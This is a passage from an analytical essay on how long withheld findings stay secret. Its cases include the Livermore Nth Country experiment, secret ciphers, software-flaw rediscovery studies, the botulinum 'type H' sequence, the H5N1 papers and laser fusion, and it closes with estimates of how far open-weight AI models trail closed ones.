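Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, later ran something closer to a controlled test. In May 1964 it asked two young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials worried that an unknown number of countries, N, might get the bomb.

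*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) gives the experiment's rules and the designers' account. David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished their doctorates and agreed to work on the project half-time. Robert Selden, an army officer with a doctorate in low-temperature physics, joined in March 1965. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember hearing of implosion before he arrived.

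The designers could read anything unclassified and ask for help with calculations. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing to a committee of senior staff, who stood in for the support groups a real country would have. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which collects and publishes declassified documents, the laboratory required written descriptions so that nobody's facial expression could show the designers whether they were on the right track.

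The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The designers had a rough design by December 1965 and a complete draft of their final report a year later, after about three person-years. They kept underestimating how long they needed, and at one stage thought they could finish in "a month or two". They also chose a difficult type of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and wrote that they could have submitted a simpler one much sooner. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. A determined group might therefore have produced a basic design in less than the two and a half years that the project took.

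Nobody built the bomb, but Livermore staff calculated how it would perform, using computer programs the designers did not have. The results differed from some of the designers' predictions. Eby and Germain thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted, but Dobson later recalled being told that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Censors have removed the laboratory's main conclusions from the released report, and the Nuclear Museum points out that these deletions make it hard to tell exactly what the reviewers objected to.

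Under the rules, the designers could assume that any material could be made in any shape. The experiment therefore tested only whether outsiders could reconstruct a design, and left out most of what Groves had expected to slow a rival down. According to an estimate in one appendix, plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, employ several hundred people and cost about $10 million a year to run. The designers were also not typical physicists. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank, who had coordinated the technical questions, suggested that they could not, and said that these three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates.

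In other ways the designers were worse off than a real team, because they could not argue over their ideas with experienced colleagues or learn from mistakes while building a device. They wrote that Los Alamos had more people, more experience and some of the world's best physicists, but that they had the advantage of knowing a bomb could be built. They also had two decades of open literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors, which had grown since 1945 for reasons mostly unrelated to bombs. Other people's publications can thus make a finding easier to reconstruct even if its holder keeps it secret.

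The experiment took place inside a weapons laboratory, so the designers recorded anything that might have been a leak. In autumn 1965 a secretary hurried round their building collecting seminar notices that someone had apparently distributed before they were declassified. The designers had already been studying the type of atom that the seminar was about, and they inferred from the commotion that it mattered to the laboratory. They also noted that some remarks by colleagues were possible leaks only because the speakers knew about weapons, and would have meant nothing from a friend who didn't.

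Details of the experiment were secret, but Frank told officials that the designers' success and their use of only unclassified sources were not. The laboratory was thus willing to reveal that reconstruction from such sources was feasible.

### Hydrogen bombs in secret and in print

The Livermore designers saw no way to produce a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. But in December 1966 they wrote that China might test one within about a year, if news reports about its earlier tests were accurate. China tested one in June 1967.

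In 1951, American physicists found the design that made large hydrogen bombs practical, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of this type in 1955, Britain in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. These tests came four to 17 years after the American discovery, but much of the difference comes from when each country began. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later. France had tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and took another eight and a half years. Both countries knew from others' tests that hydrogen bombs worked, so that knowledge can't explain why China was faster. Differences in people, priorities and hints from abroad may all have mattered.

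The public had to wait much longer. In 1979 Howard Morland, an antinuclear activist, wrote an article for *The Progressive* magazine that claimed to explain the 1951 design. Wellerstein recounts that the Energy Department declared the article Restricted Data and obtained a temporary injunction against publishing it. The appeal judges doubted that something Morland had derived from readily available information could be a secret. The government dropped the case before they ruled, and the magazine printed the article that November.

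Fear and restraint, as well as the difficulty of the idea, explain why outsiders took 28 years to reconstruct it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed severe penalties for mishandling Restricted Data, including death, and nobody was sure whether the law covered private work. Wellerstein finds no significant attempt to challenge the restrictions in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1970s several students designed atomic bombs to show how much information was already public, but they agreed to censor themselves. Morland also set out only to explain how such a bomb works, while the four governments had to build one.

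### Three secrets about ciphers

Cryptographers need little equipment, so their secrets are a better test of how long a finding can last when outsiders lack only the idea.

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to have to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in a secret paper that this was unnecessary in principle, but he had no practical method. His colleagues spent three years looking for one. Then Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening.

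Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, now called public-key cryptography, in 1976. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced essentially the same method that Cocks had found. GCHQ did not acknowledge its own work until 1997. It had kept the idea secret for about six years and the method for about four before the Americans published theirs, and there is no sign that its work helped them. In both countries, the search for a method began only after someone had proposed the general idea.

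A secret at IBM lasted longer. By 1974 the team designing what became the Data Encryption Standard, an American government cipher, knew of a powerful attack that compares how a cipher scrambles pairs of slightly different messages. IBM built the cipher to resist the attack and kept the method secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's counterpart to GCHQ. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the same method, which they called differential cryptanalysis, and found that the standard resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that this resistance was deliberate.

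For most of those 16 years, anyone could read the cipher's design, including the parts IBM had chosen to resist the attack. IBM had withheld only its reasons for choosing them, so outsiders could tell that the parts were unusual but not what they were for.

The last case involves a hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint. It fails if someone can find two files with the same fingerprint. The American government published a hash function now known as SHA-0 in 1993 and replaced it with a slightly altered version in 1995. The NSA had found a flaw but did not say what it was. In 1998 two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack that would find matching fingerprints for SHA-0 in about half a million times fewer steps than a random search. The attack did not work on the corrected version.

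The correction was an unusually precise feasibility signal, because anyone could compare the two versions and see which step the agency had changed. That probably helps explain why outsiders took about three years to find the flaw in SHA-0 but 16 to find differential cryptanalysis. But by the late 1990s, far more people were also doing public research on ciphers, and they could build on Biham and Shamir's work. We also don't know whether Chabaud and Joux found exactly what the NSA had found.

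### Flaws that two people find

Records of software flaws cover thousands of findings, so they are a better guide than a few famous cases to how often outsiders find what somebody else is hiding. Governments care about this rate because their agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret and use it for spying. If other people are likely to find the same flaw, keeping it secret leaves the public open to attack.

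*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it independently, and found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent.

| Software | Flaws | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
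| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The first version of the paper gave a higher rate, between 15 and 20 per cent, according to Naked Security, a computer security news site. The researchers lowered the figures after finding that some duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw repeatedly, or from one person reporting a flaw twice.

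*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), published the same year, reported a much lower figure. Ablon and Bogart, who worked at the American research institute RAND, had obtained rare access to data on more than 200 flaws that a private group had found and turned into working attacks. Outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given stock of these flaws within a year, and less than 1 per cent within 90 days.

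The two studies counted different things.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws | Ones that a private group had found and could exploit | Serious ones that people had reported to the software's makers |
| Which software | About 60% closed source, mostly Microsoft's | Open source |
| Period | 2002–2016 | 2009–2017 |
| What counts as rediscovery | Somebody else finds the flaw and makes it public | A second party reports the flaw, normally before a repair is available |

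The flaws in RAND's collection were probably harder to find than those that Herr and colleagues studied. A group that wants to keep using a flaw has good reason to prefer one that others are unlikely to find, while people who report flaws to the maker have no such reason and may be paid for whatever they find. Skilled attackers can also use flaws that are awkward to exploit, which less capable searchers might pass over. RAND's figure may therefore be the better guide for an intelligence agency, and Herr and colleagues' higher figure the better guide for a software company deciding how quickly to fix a flaw.

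Both methods also miss some rediscoveries. Once a repair is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues' records mostly end at that point. Criminals rarely report what they find. Software makers may also not record a second report of the same flaw. For example, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for years until Google's Neel Mehta and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta.

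RAND's method misses anyone who finds a flaw and says nothing. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry mainly about foreign agencies secretly finding the same flaws. If an agency found one of the 200 flaws and quietly used it, RAND would still count that flaw as secret.

Other errors push the rate up. People sometimes report a flaw several times under different names to collect more than one reward. Some apparently independent discoveries are also not fully independent. If a well-known researcher publishes several flaws in one program, others will start looking there, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Two people may then find the same flaw because they both followed that researcher.

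Ablon and Bogart's own figures are hard to reconcile. They estimated that the flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, with a quarter lasting no more than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. If each flaw has the same chance of becoming public every year, as in Commey's model of substitutes, an average life of 6.9 years means that about 13.5 per cent become public in the first year. That is more than twice Ablon and Bogart's 5.7 per cent and close to Herr and colleagues' overall rate. Part of the difference may come from flaws that became public without an outsider finding them. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* thought that the average life was nearer to one year, and the maximum three.

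When outsiders find the same flaw, they often find it soon after the first report. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within about a month. For Android, the share of flaws found again was 13.9 per cent after one month, 20.2 per cent after three and 21.9 per cent after a year. The increase probably slows partly because makers repair the flaws and people stop reporting them, so a flaw that is not reported again in the first few months may still be found later.

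These rates describe discoveries people made with tools from 2017 or earlier. AI models that can search code for flaws could raise the rates by adding searchers and by giving many of them the same tool. Herr and colleagues treated shared tools as an ordinary cause of rediscovery, since an attacker can run the same open-source testing program as a defender. If a thousand people use one model to examine the same code, their findings will probably overlap more than if each had worked by hand. Someone withholding a flaw in 2026 should therefore not rely on a rate from 2017, although defenders with the same tools may also repair more flaws before anyone exploits them.

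### What separates long gaps from short ones

| Finding | Withheld from | Reached by others | Gap | What helped them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implosion, as an idea | 1943 | Pennsylvania physicists, 1946 | 3 years | Hiroshima and the Smyth Report |
| Working atomic bomb | 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years | Theft, Hiroshima and the Smyth Report |
| Atomic bomb design, on paper | 1945 | Livermore's three physicists, 1966 | 21 years, though they began in 1964 | Knowing that bombs worked; later open literature |
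| Working hydrogen bomb | 1951 | Soviet Union, 1955; Britain, 1957; China, 1967; France, 1968 | 4 to 17 years | Earlier tests; possibly foreign hints |
| Hydrogen bomb, as an idea in print | 1951 | Morland, 1979 | 28 years | Earlier tests and available information |
| Public-key cryptography, as an idea | 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years | No known help |
| Cocks's method | 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years | Diffie and Hellman's published question |
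| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years | The cipher's published design |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | By 1995 | Chabaud and Joux, 1998 | At least 3 years | The published correction |
| Privately held software flaws | 2002–2016 | Various | 6.9 years on average | Varied |

Several of these gaps are longer than the one to five years that the Defense Science Board guessed in 1970. But the table measures from when the holder had the finding, and for part of that time nobody else may have been looking. The Livermore case is the clearest example, because 19 of the 21 years passed before the laboratory asked the physicists to start. A holder who wants to know how long a secret will last needs to estimate when somebody will start looking and how long the work will then take.

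A finding does not reliably stay secret just because using it requires expensive equipment. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb, which takes an enormous industrial effort to build, four years after the Americans found the design. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of print for 16 years even though it requires very little equipment. The cost of equipment mainly keeps out individuals and small countries, and does much less to stop a large state that has decided to pay.

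The number of people looking more directly affects how long a finding stays secret. Suppose each expert working on a problem has a 1 per cent chance a year of solving it, independently of the others. The average wait for a solution is then about ten years with ten experts and about six months with 200. Few people outside government studied ciphers in 1974, so IBM and the NSA had little public competition. Many people search Chrome and Android for flaws, and some earn money from what they find.

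Knowing the question probably shortens the gap most, because more people work on it and they know where to look. Cocks solved Ellis's problem in an evening after hearing it. The Pennsylvania physicists knew that a bomb had worked, and Chabaud and Joux could see what the NSA had changed. The outsiders who took 16 years to discover differential cryptanalysis had a published cipher to study, but nobody had announced that a new kind of attack existed. These are only a few cases, though, and they differ in other ways too.

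Gaps are easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Ablon and Bogart found that none of the features they examined, including the type of flaw, the kind of software and whether its source code was open, reliably indicated whether a flaw would have a long or short life. Their analysis covered only 127 flaws, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, if an expert group with detailed records can't tell which of its secrets will last, an official with a single secret will find it even harder.

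### Secrets that are still secret

The table includes bombs and ciphers only if somebody eventually reached the finding and we heard about it. Findings that are still secret are missing, and some may have stayed secret for decades, so the average gap in any such list is likely to be too short.

Suppose a laboratory has ten secrets. Outsiders discover five of them after two years each, and the other five are still secret after ten years. The five discovered secrets lasted an average of two years. But all ten have lasted a total of 60 years, with one discovery for every 12 years of secrecy. If the rate of discovery is constant, 12 years is a better estimate of how long a secret lasts on average.

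This problem affects RAND's study less than the historical cases. More than half of the flaws in its collection were still unknown to the public, and Ablon and Bogart used statistical methods that count each of those flaws as having lasted at least until the study. That is one reason to take the 6.9-year average seriously, even though it comes from a single private group whose data other researchers can't examine.

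In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools taken from the NSA. Herr and colleagues note that, of five serious flaws in one release, one had already been found by somebody else and repaired by the maker. They warn against relying on this 20 per cent rate because nobody outside the NSA knows how large its collection of flaws was or whether those five were typical.

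Other errors make the gaps look too long. A rival that reconstructs a finding will often keep it secret too, so the table may show only the first public date. Before GCHQ disclosed its work in 1997, for example, anyone relying on the open literature would have dated the discovery of public-key cryptography to 1976, six years after Ellis's paper. A foreign agency might likewise have found differential cryptanalysis years before Biham and Shamir did. In that case, the NSA's secrecy would have protected American ciphers from academics for longer than from spies.

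## When the people kept out were the ones who could check

When a finding is withheld from the people who could check it or develop defenses, a mistake in it can go unnoticed for as long as it stays secret. This happened between 2011 and 2014 with a poison that its discoverers believed no existing medicine could treat.

### The eighth botulinum toxin

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. By 1970 scientists had identified seven types, A to G. They tell them apart mainly by which antitoxin works, since an antitoxin made against one type does not neutralise the others. The American government stockpiles antitoxin against all seven in case of a terrorist attack.

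A team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health found what looked like an eighth type of botulinum toxin in a sample from a baby with botulism. *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, an article from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, reports that none of the seven antitoxins available from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) protected mice from the toxin. The team then used rabbits to make its own antitoxin, which protected mice but was fairly weak.

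In October 2013 the team announced "type H" in two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. The papers left out the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal waived its rule that authors must deposit sequences in a public database. The plan was to release the sequence once somebody developed an antitoxin.

If the toxin really was untreatable, the case for leaving out the sequence was strong, because a skilled person might have used it to make the toxin and hospitals would have had no antitoxin for the victims. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (2013), Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues praised the decision as responsible and expected the need for it to be temporary. But they asked how other scientists would get the data to confirm the work and develop treatments, and who would decide which scientists could have it.

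According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), one of the journal's reviewers objected to publishing the paper without the sequence because the reviewer thought it would have little value for medicine or biodefence. The reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, and suggested waiting a year or two before publishing everything.

In principle the sequence was an objective secret, because any well-equipped laboratory could have read it from the bacterium. But only one known strain made the toxin, and Arnon's laboratory had it. Other experts had the skill and equipment to reconstruct the finding but no sample of the strain to study, so in Commey's terms their rate of finding a substitute was close to zero.

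### Who asked, and what they got

The journal had agreed only to withhold the sequence from publication. Other laboratories also asked for the strain itself, and NPR established what happened next from interviews and internal emails.

| Who asked | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | The strain | Asked in 2011 and received it in January 2014 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH), biodefence office | A live strain for the government to evaluate | Still asking in September 2012 |
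| US Army's infectious disease institute | The strain, to test treatments and vaccines | Asked in May 2012; in April 2014 its scientist regretted the delay |
| Andreas Rummel, Hannover Medical School | The sequence, or even part of it | Refused |
| Eric Johnson, University of Wisconsin | The strain or the sequence | Refused |

On 29 May 2012 Arnon met officials from several of these agencies. Leonard Smith, the Army scientist, recalled that everyone there from the government wanted the strain so they could test whether the stockpiled treatments worked. That September an NIH official wrote to Arnon that he had run out of constructive ways to pursue the matter and would "simply declare defeat" if Arnon would not share the strain.

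A biosecurity policy would not normally exclude these people. The CDC supplied the antitoxins that Arnon's team had used, and Johnson had studied botulinum toxins for 30 years in a laboratory approved to handle the most dangerous agents.

Rummel said that when he asked for the sequence, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel took this to mean that Iranian scientists might use the information to make a weapon. Arnon also worried about hackers and California's public records law, under which anyone could request the sequence. His team deleted emails that might reveal it and kept it off computer hard drives.

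Those are understandable reasons to limit copies of the sequence, but they do much less to explain why the CDC had to wait more than two years for the strain. The department later said it did not usually identify agents that might matter to national security, and that it had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat. Smith, who described himself as Arnon's friend, respected his judgement but wished the Army had received the information two years earlier.

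The delay also undermined the plan for ending the secrecy. Arnon's team intended to release the sequence once there was an antitoxin, but other laboratories needed the strain to find out whether one already existed.

It was also unclear who had approved the secrecy. The journal's editors wrote that the authors had consulted government agencies and received approval to publish while withholding the sequence. Korch (2014) corrected this on behalf of the Department of Health and Human Services in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*. Officials had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department, which had told reporters that it acted at the request of federal agencies, withdrew that claim in April 2014. The editors had agreed to an exception because they believed the government had approved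 it and because, they said, they expected the authors to share strains and data with reputable scientists. That sharing did not take place.

### What the CDC found

Once the CDC had the strain, it needed less than a year to show that the stockpiled antitoxin worked against the toxin. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* reported in December 2014 that the antitoxin protected mice, and that studies of nerve cells had given the same result. The toxin was a natural hybrid. The part that damages nerves resembled type F, but the part that the immune system mainly recognises resembled type A, so antibodies against type A worked.

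Government scientists worked out the sequence again from the strain and published it that same month in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014). Rummel, whom Arnon had refused even a partial sequence, co-wrote the paper. The CDC published its full results in June 2015.

Johnson had already come close to the answer using only the published data. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014), he pointed out that a combination of antitoxins, including those for types A and F, had protected the mice in the Californian experiments. He inferred that the toxin was mainly a hybrid of those two types, and noted that hybrids of types C and D had also resisted the antitoxin for either type alone. He questioned whether the team had checked that its antitoxins worked properly. To prove that the toxin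 was a hybrid, he needed the strain or the sequence.

In CIDRAP's June 2015 news article *Study*, the CDC scientist Susan Maslanka guessed that the antitoxins seemed to fail in California because the team there had used an older military product that had become less potent. The discoverers emphasise the dose instead. *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin* (2016), by Fan, Barash, Arnon and colleagues, reports that the original experiments did neutralise the toxin, but only with a very large amount of antitoxin.

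The same group later argued that the toxin was still a concern. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019), Fan, Barash and colleagues report that it took about 500 times as much of the licensed antitoxin to neutralise as an ordinary type A toxin, and calculate that one vial might be too little for some patients. The review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* gives a range of 20 to more than 500 times, depending on the antitoxin. The toxin was treatable, as the CDC had found, but its discoverers had some reason to consider it unusually dangerous.

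This makes it easier to defend keeping the sequence out of print, but harder to defend the delay in sharing the strain. If the existing antitoxin worked only in large doses, the people managing the national stockpile needed to know that. If it had not worked at all, they would have lost more than two years when they could have been developing another. Patients elsewhere may also have been at risk. Rummel said diagnostic laboratories could not identify anyone poisoned by the new toxin without at least part of the sequence.

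If the CDC had received the strain at the end of 2011 and worked at the same pace, it would have had an answer by the end of 2012, about ten months before the papers appeared. The authors might then never have needed to withhold the sequence. Caution about publication was reasonable given what was known in October 2013, but the department had already passed up the easiest way to learn more.

Paul Keim, a geneticist who had co-written the editorial praising the redaction, reached a similar view in 2015. He still thought the journal had handled a hard problem well, but said the strain could have gone to other laboratories sooner, perhaps before publication, and that the authors could have given other researchers the sequence in confidence.

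### Two papers on bird flu

Keim had also chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government on research that others might misuse. In 2011 the board had tried to arrange this kind of limited sharing but failed.

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on altered H5N1 viruses that could spread between ferrets through the air. Researchers often use ferrets to study how flu might spread among people. The NIH had funded both projects.

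The board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government passed this request on to them on 20 December 2011, a step that CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called unprecedented. According to Casadevall and colleagues, the board thought that misuse could have grave consequences and that publishing the details offered too little immediate public benefit to justify the risk.

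Some outsiders needed the details, such as laboratories that monitor bird flu, which could compare the changes in the altered viruses with those they found in nature. An NIH statement reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 Transmissible Research* (2012) said the government was working on secure access for people with "a legitimate need". The redaction the board had recommended therefore depended on a system for sharing the details that nobody had yet set up.

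The obstacle was export control law, which restricts sending sensitive technology and information abroad. According to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*, these laws apply when somebody has to withhold information for security reasons, and would have made it impossible to share the missing details. Casadevall and colleagues report that the board learned after several months that, for this and other reasons, the journals had to publish everything or nothing.

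On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The government agreed in April, and the papers appeared in May and June.

The board had other reasons to reconsider. The researchers had clarified their manuscripts. Members also considered advice from flu experts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information, according to the *NIH Statement* (2012) published by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that he thought members now better understood why the work mattered for public health. The World Health Organization had already advised full publication.

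We can't tell how much each reason counted, but the legal problem alone could have changed a vote. A member might have preferred to share the details only with flu laboratories, but still thought full publication was better than withholding them from everyone. Once limited sharing became impossible, that member would vote to publish without having changed their mind about the danger. According to CTV News, one member said after the March meeting that the board would have preferred to keep the details out. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the board's original fears were mistaken.

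A pause in December was reasonable, because the journals could publish the details later but could never take them back. The delay lasted only about half a year, and it is hard to point to any harm it did. The board's assumption that limited sharing would be possible was weaker, and the board could have checked it with export lawyers before making a recommendation. The problem was still unsolved when the botulinum papers came out. David Relman, a member of the board, wrote then that policymakers had only two options, unrestricted publication and formal classification. Casadevall and colleagues knew of no formal review of whether the botulinum redaction complied with export law.

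### Laser fusion

In biology, the people who withheld findings expected the secrecy to be temporary. The United States kept parts of laser fusion research secret for about two decades, while scientists abroad published similar ideas.

In laser fusion, physicists compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse and release energy. With direct drive, the laser beams strike the capsule itself. With indirect drive, they heat the inside of a small metal case around the capsule, which gives off X-rays that compress it. American scientists published the idea of laser compression in 1972, but the government classified much of the work on indirect drive because the physics overlaps with that of hydrogen bombs.

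In 1976 the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov described a related approach in lectures at American laboratories, and American officials treated what he had said as classified. In the 1980s, researchers in Osaka, Japan, and Garching, West Germany, published work on indirect drive. Americans with security clearances could read these papers but could not freely discuss how they compared with their own results. Those without clearances could work on direct drive, as the University of Rochester did, but could not properly judge whether the secret alternative was better. The Energy Department declassified most of the subject in December 1993.

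The secrecy probably slowed American research as well as outside scrutiny of it. Quist cites studies that found scientists pass on detailed techniques best in person, through discussions and demonstrations. Quist writes that scientists in classified fields mostly rely on written reports, and that they may be unable to discuss a problem fully even with a cleared colleague in another group.

Officials did not always have to take such losses into account. A chapter of Quist's manual, available on the FAS website, describes the standards that the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors have used for releasing different kinds of nuclear information. The strictest allowed release only if it would not help hostile nations at all, regardless of any benefit to American progress. Under that standard, a classifier who knew that secrecy was holding back American laboratories still had no grounds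 to end it. Similarly, a Defense Department representative told Congress in 1971 that the department's classifiers had mostly considered how information might help an enemy, and had not considered how its release might help American industry and allies.

A foreign paper might contain the general idea without the measurements and calculations that American weapon designers had refined, and an American who commented on it could reveal which parts were right. That was a good reason for the government to be cautious in the 1970s, when few people outside the weapons laboratories understood the subject, but a poor one for keeping the whole approach secret once foreign groups were publishing their own experiments. The government could have released the general physics while still protecting results that applied directly to weapons. It is difficult to say how much sooner that would have produced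 better fusion experiments, since the work also depended on building larger lasers.

### Patents under secrecy orders

*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), by the economist Daniel Gross, provides a better basis for comparison than a single field, which can't show what would have happened without secrecy. Gross studied the American patent system during the Second World War, when the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, many in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or seeking a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended.

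Because the office restricted some inventions and not others, Gross could compare the two groups. He found that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But they also made it harder for companies to sell products based on the restricted inventions and hindered later inventions that would have built on them.

Officials chose which inventions to restrict based on their military value, so the restricted ones may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how much later work they inspired. An order hid the invention and also delayed the inventor's patent, so some of the commercial loss may have come from the lack of legal protection. A laboratory that only withholds a measurement would not have that loss.

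The government had good reason to issue such orders in wartime. An enemy could have used a published radar design within months, whereas many of the commercial benefits could wait until after the war. Gross's results show that the orders still reduced invention, but we can't judge from them whether the protection was worth that loss, because patent records don't show what the enemy would have done with the designs.

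## How quickly rival AI developers reach withheld capabilities

AI developers release new models every few months, and outside researchers run the same tests on them. Researchers can therefore measure how long a rival took to match the score of another company's model. That lag is usually longer than the lead gained through secrecy, because the rival would have needed some time even if the first company had published everything it knew.

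### GPT-2 and o1

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the weights of the largest version of GPT-2 until 264 days after announcing the model, according to Commey. Anyone could download the model after that, so the policy delayed rivals by at most 264 days, and by less if they trained something similar in the meantime. OpenAI had also said at the start what the model could do, which revealed that such a model was feasible.

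In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1's release 130 days after that of the first public model to reach the same score. Counting back 130 days from R1's release gives the date of the o1 preview.

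Other comparisons are less favourable to R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the WeirdML test, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. The four months therefore measure only how long a rival took to reach a similar score on one index, and an equally useful product may have taken longer.

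On WeirdML, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI kept the training method secret for both GPT-4 and o1, so secrecy alone can't explain why the lag was three times as long for GPT-4 as for o1. To match GPT-4, a rival had to pay for a very large training run, whatever it knew. DeepSeek could build R1 on a model it had already trained. It also didn't need to find OpenAI's own method, only one that worked, and the release of o1 had shown that such a method existed. We don't know when DeepSeek started, so it may have done part of the work before the o1 preview.

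### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months in Epoch's previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

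The result depends on what "significantly better" means. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the gap rose to six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 with that of older models. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. When AISI had it attack a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours to work through, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI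 considers the network test weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the model four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 analysis that found GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking.

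Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. It calculates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla fitted the trends to a short period, and it campaigns for open software.

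| Measured by | Ability | Model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 2026 | 4.4 months |
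| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days at release |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between six and ten months during most of 2025, whereas Epoch found that the general gap had widened slightly.

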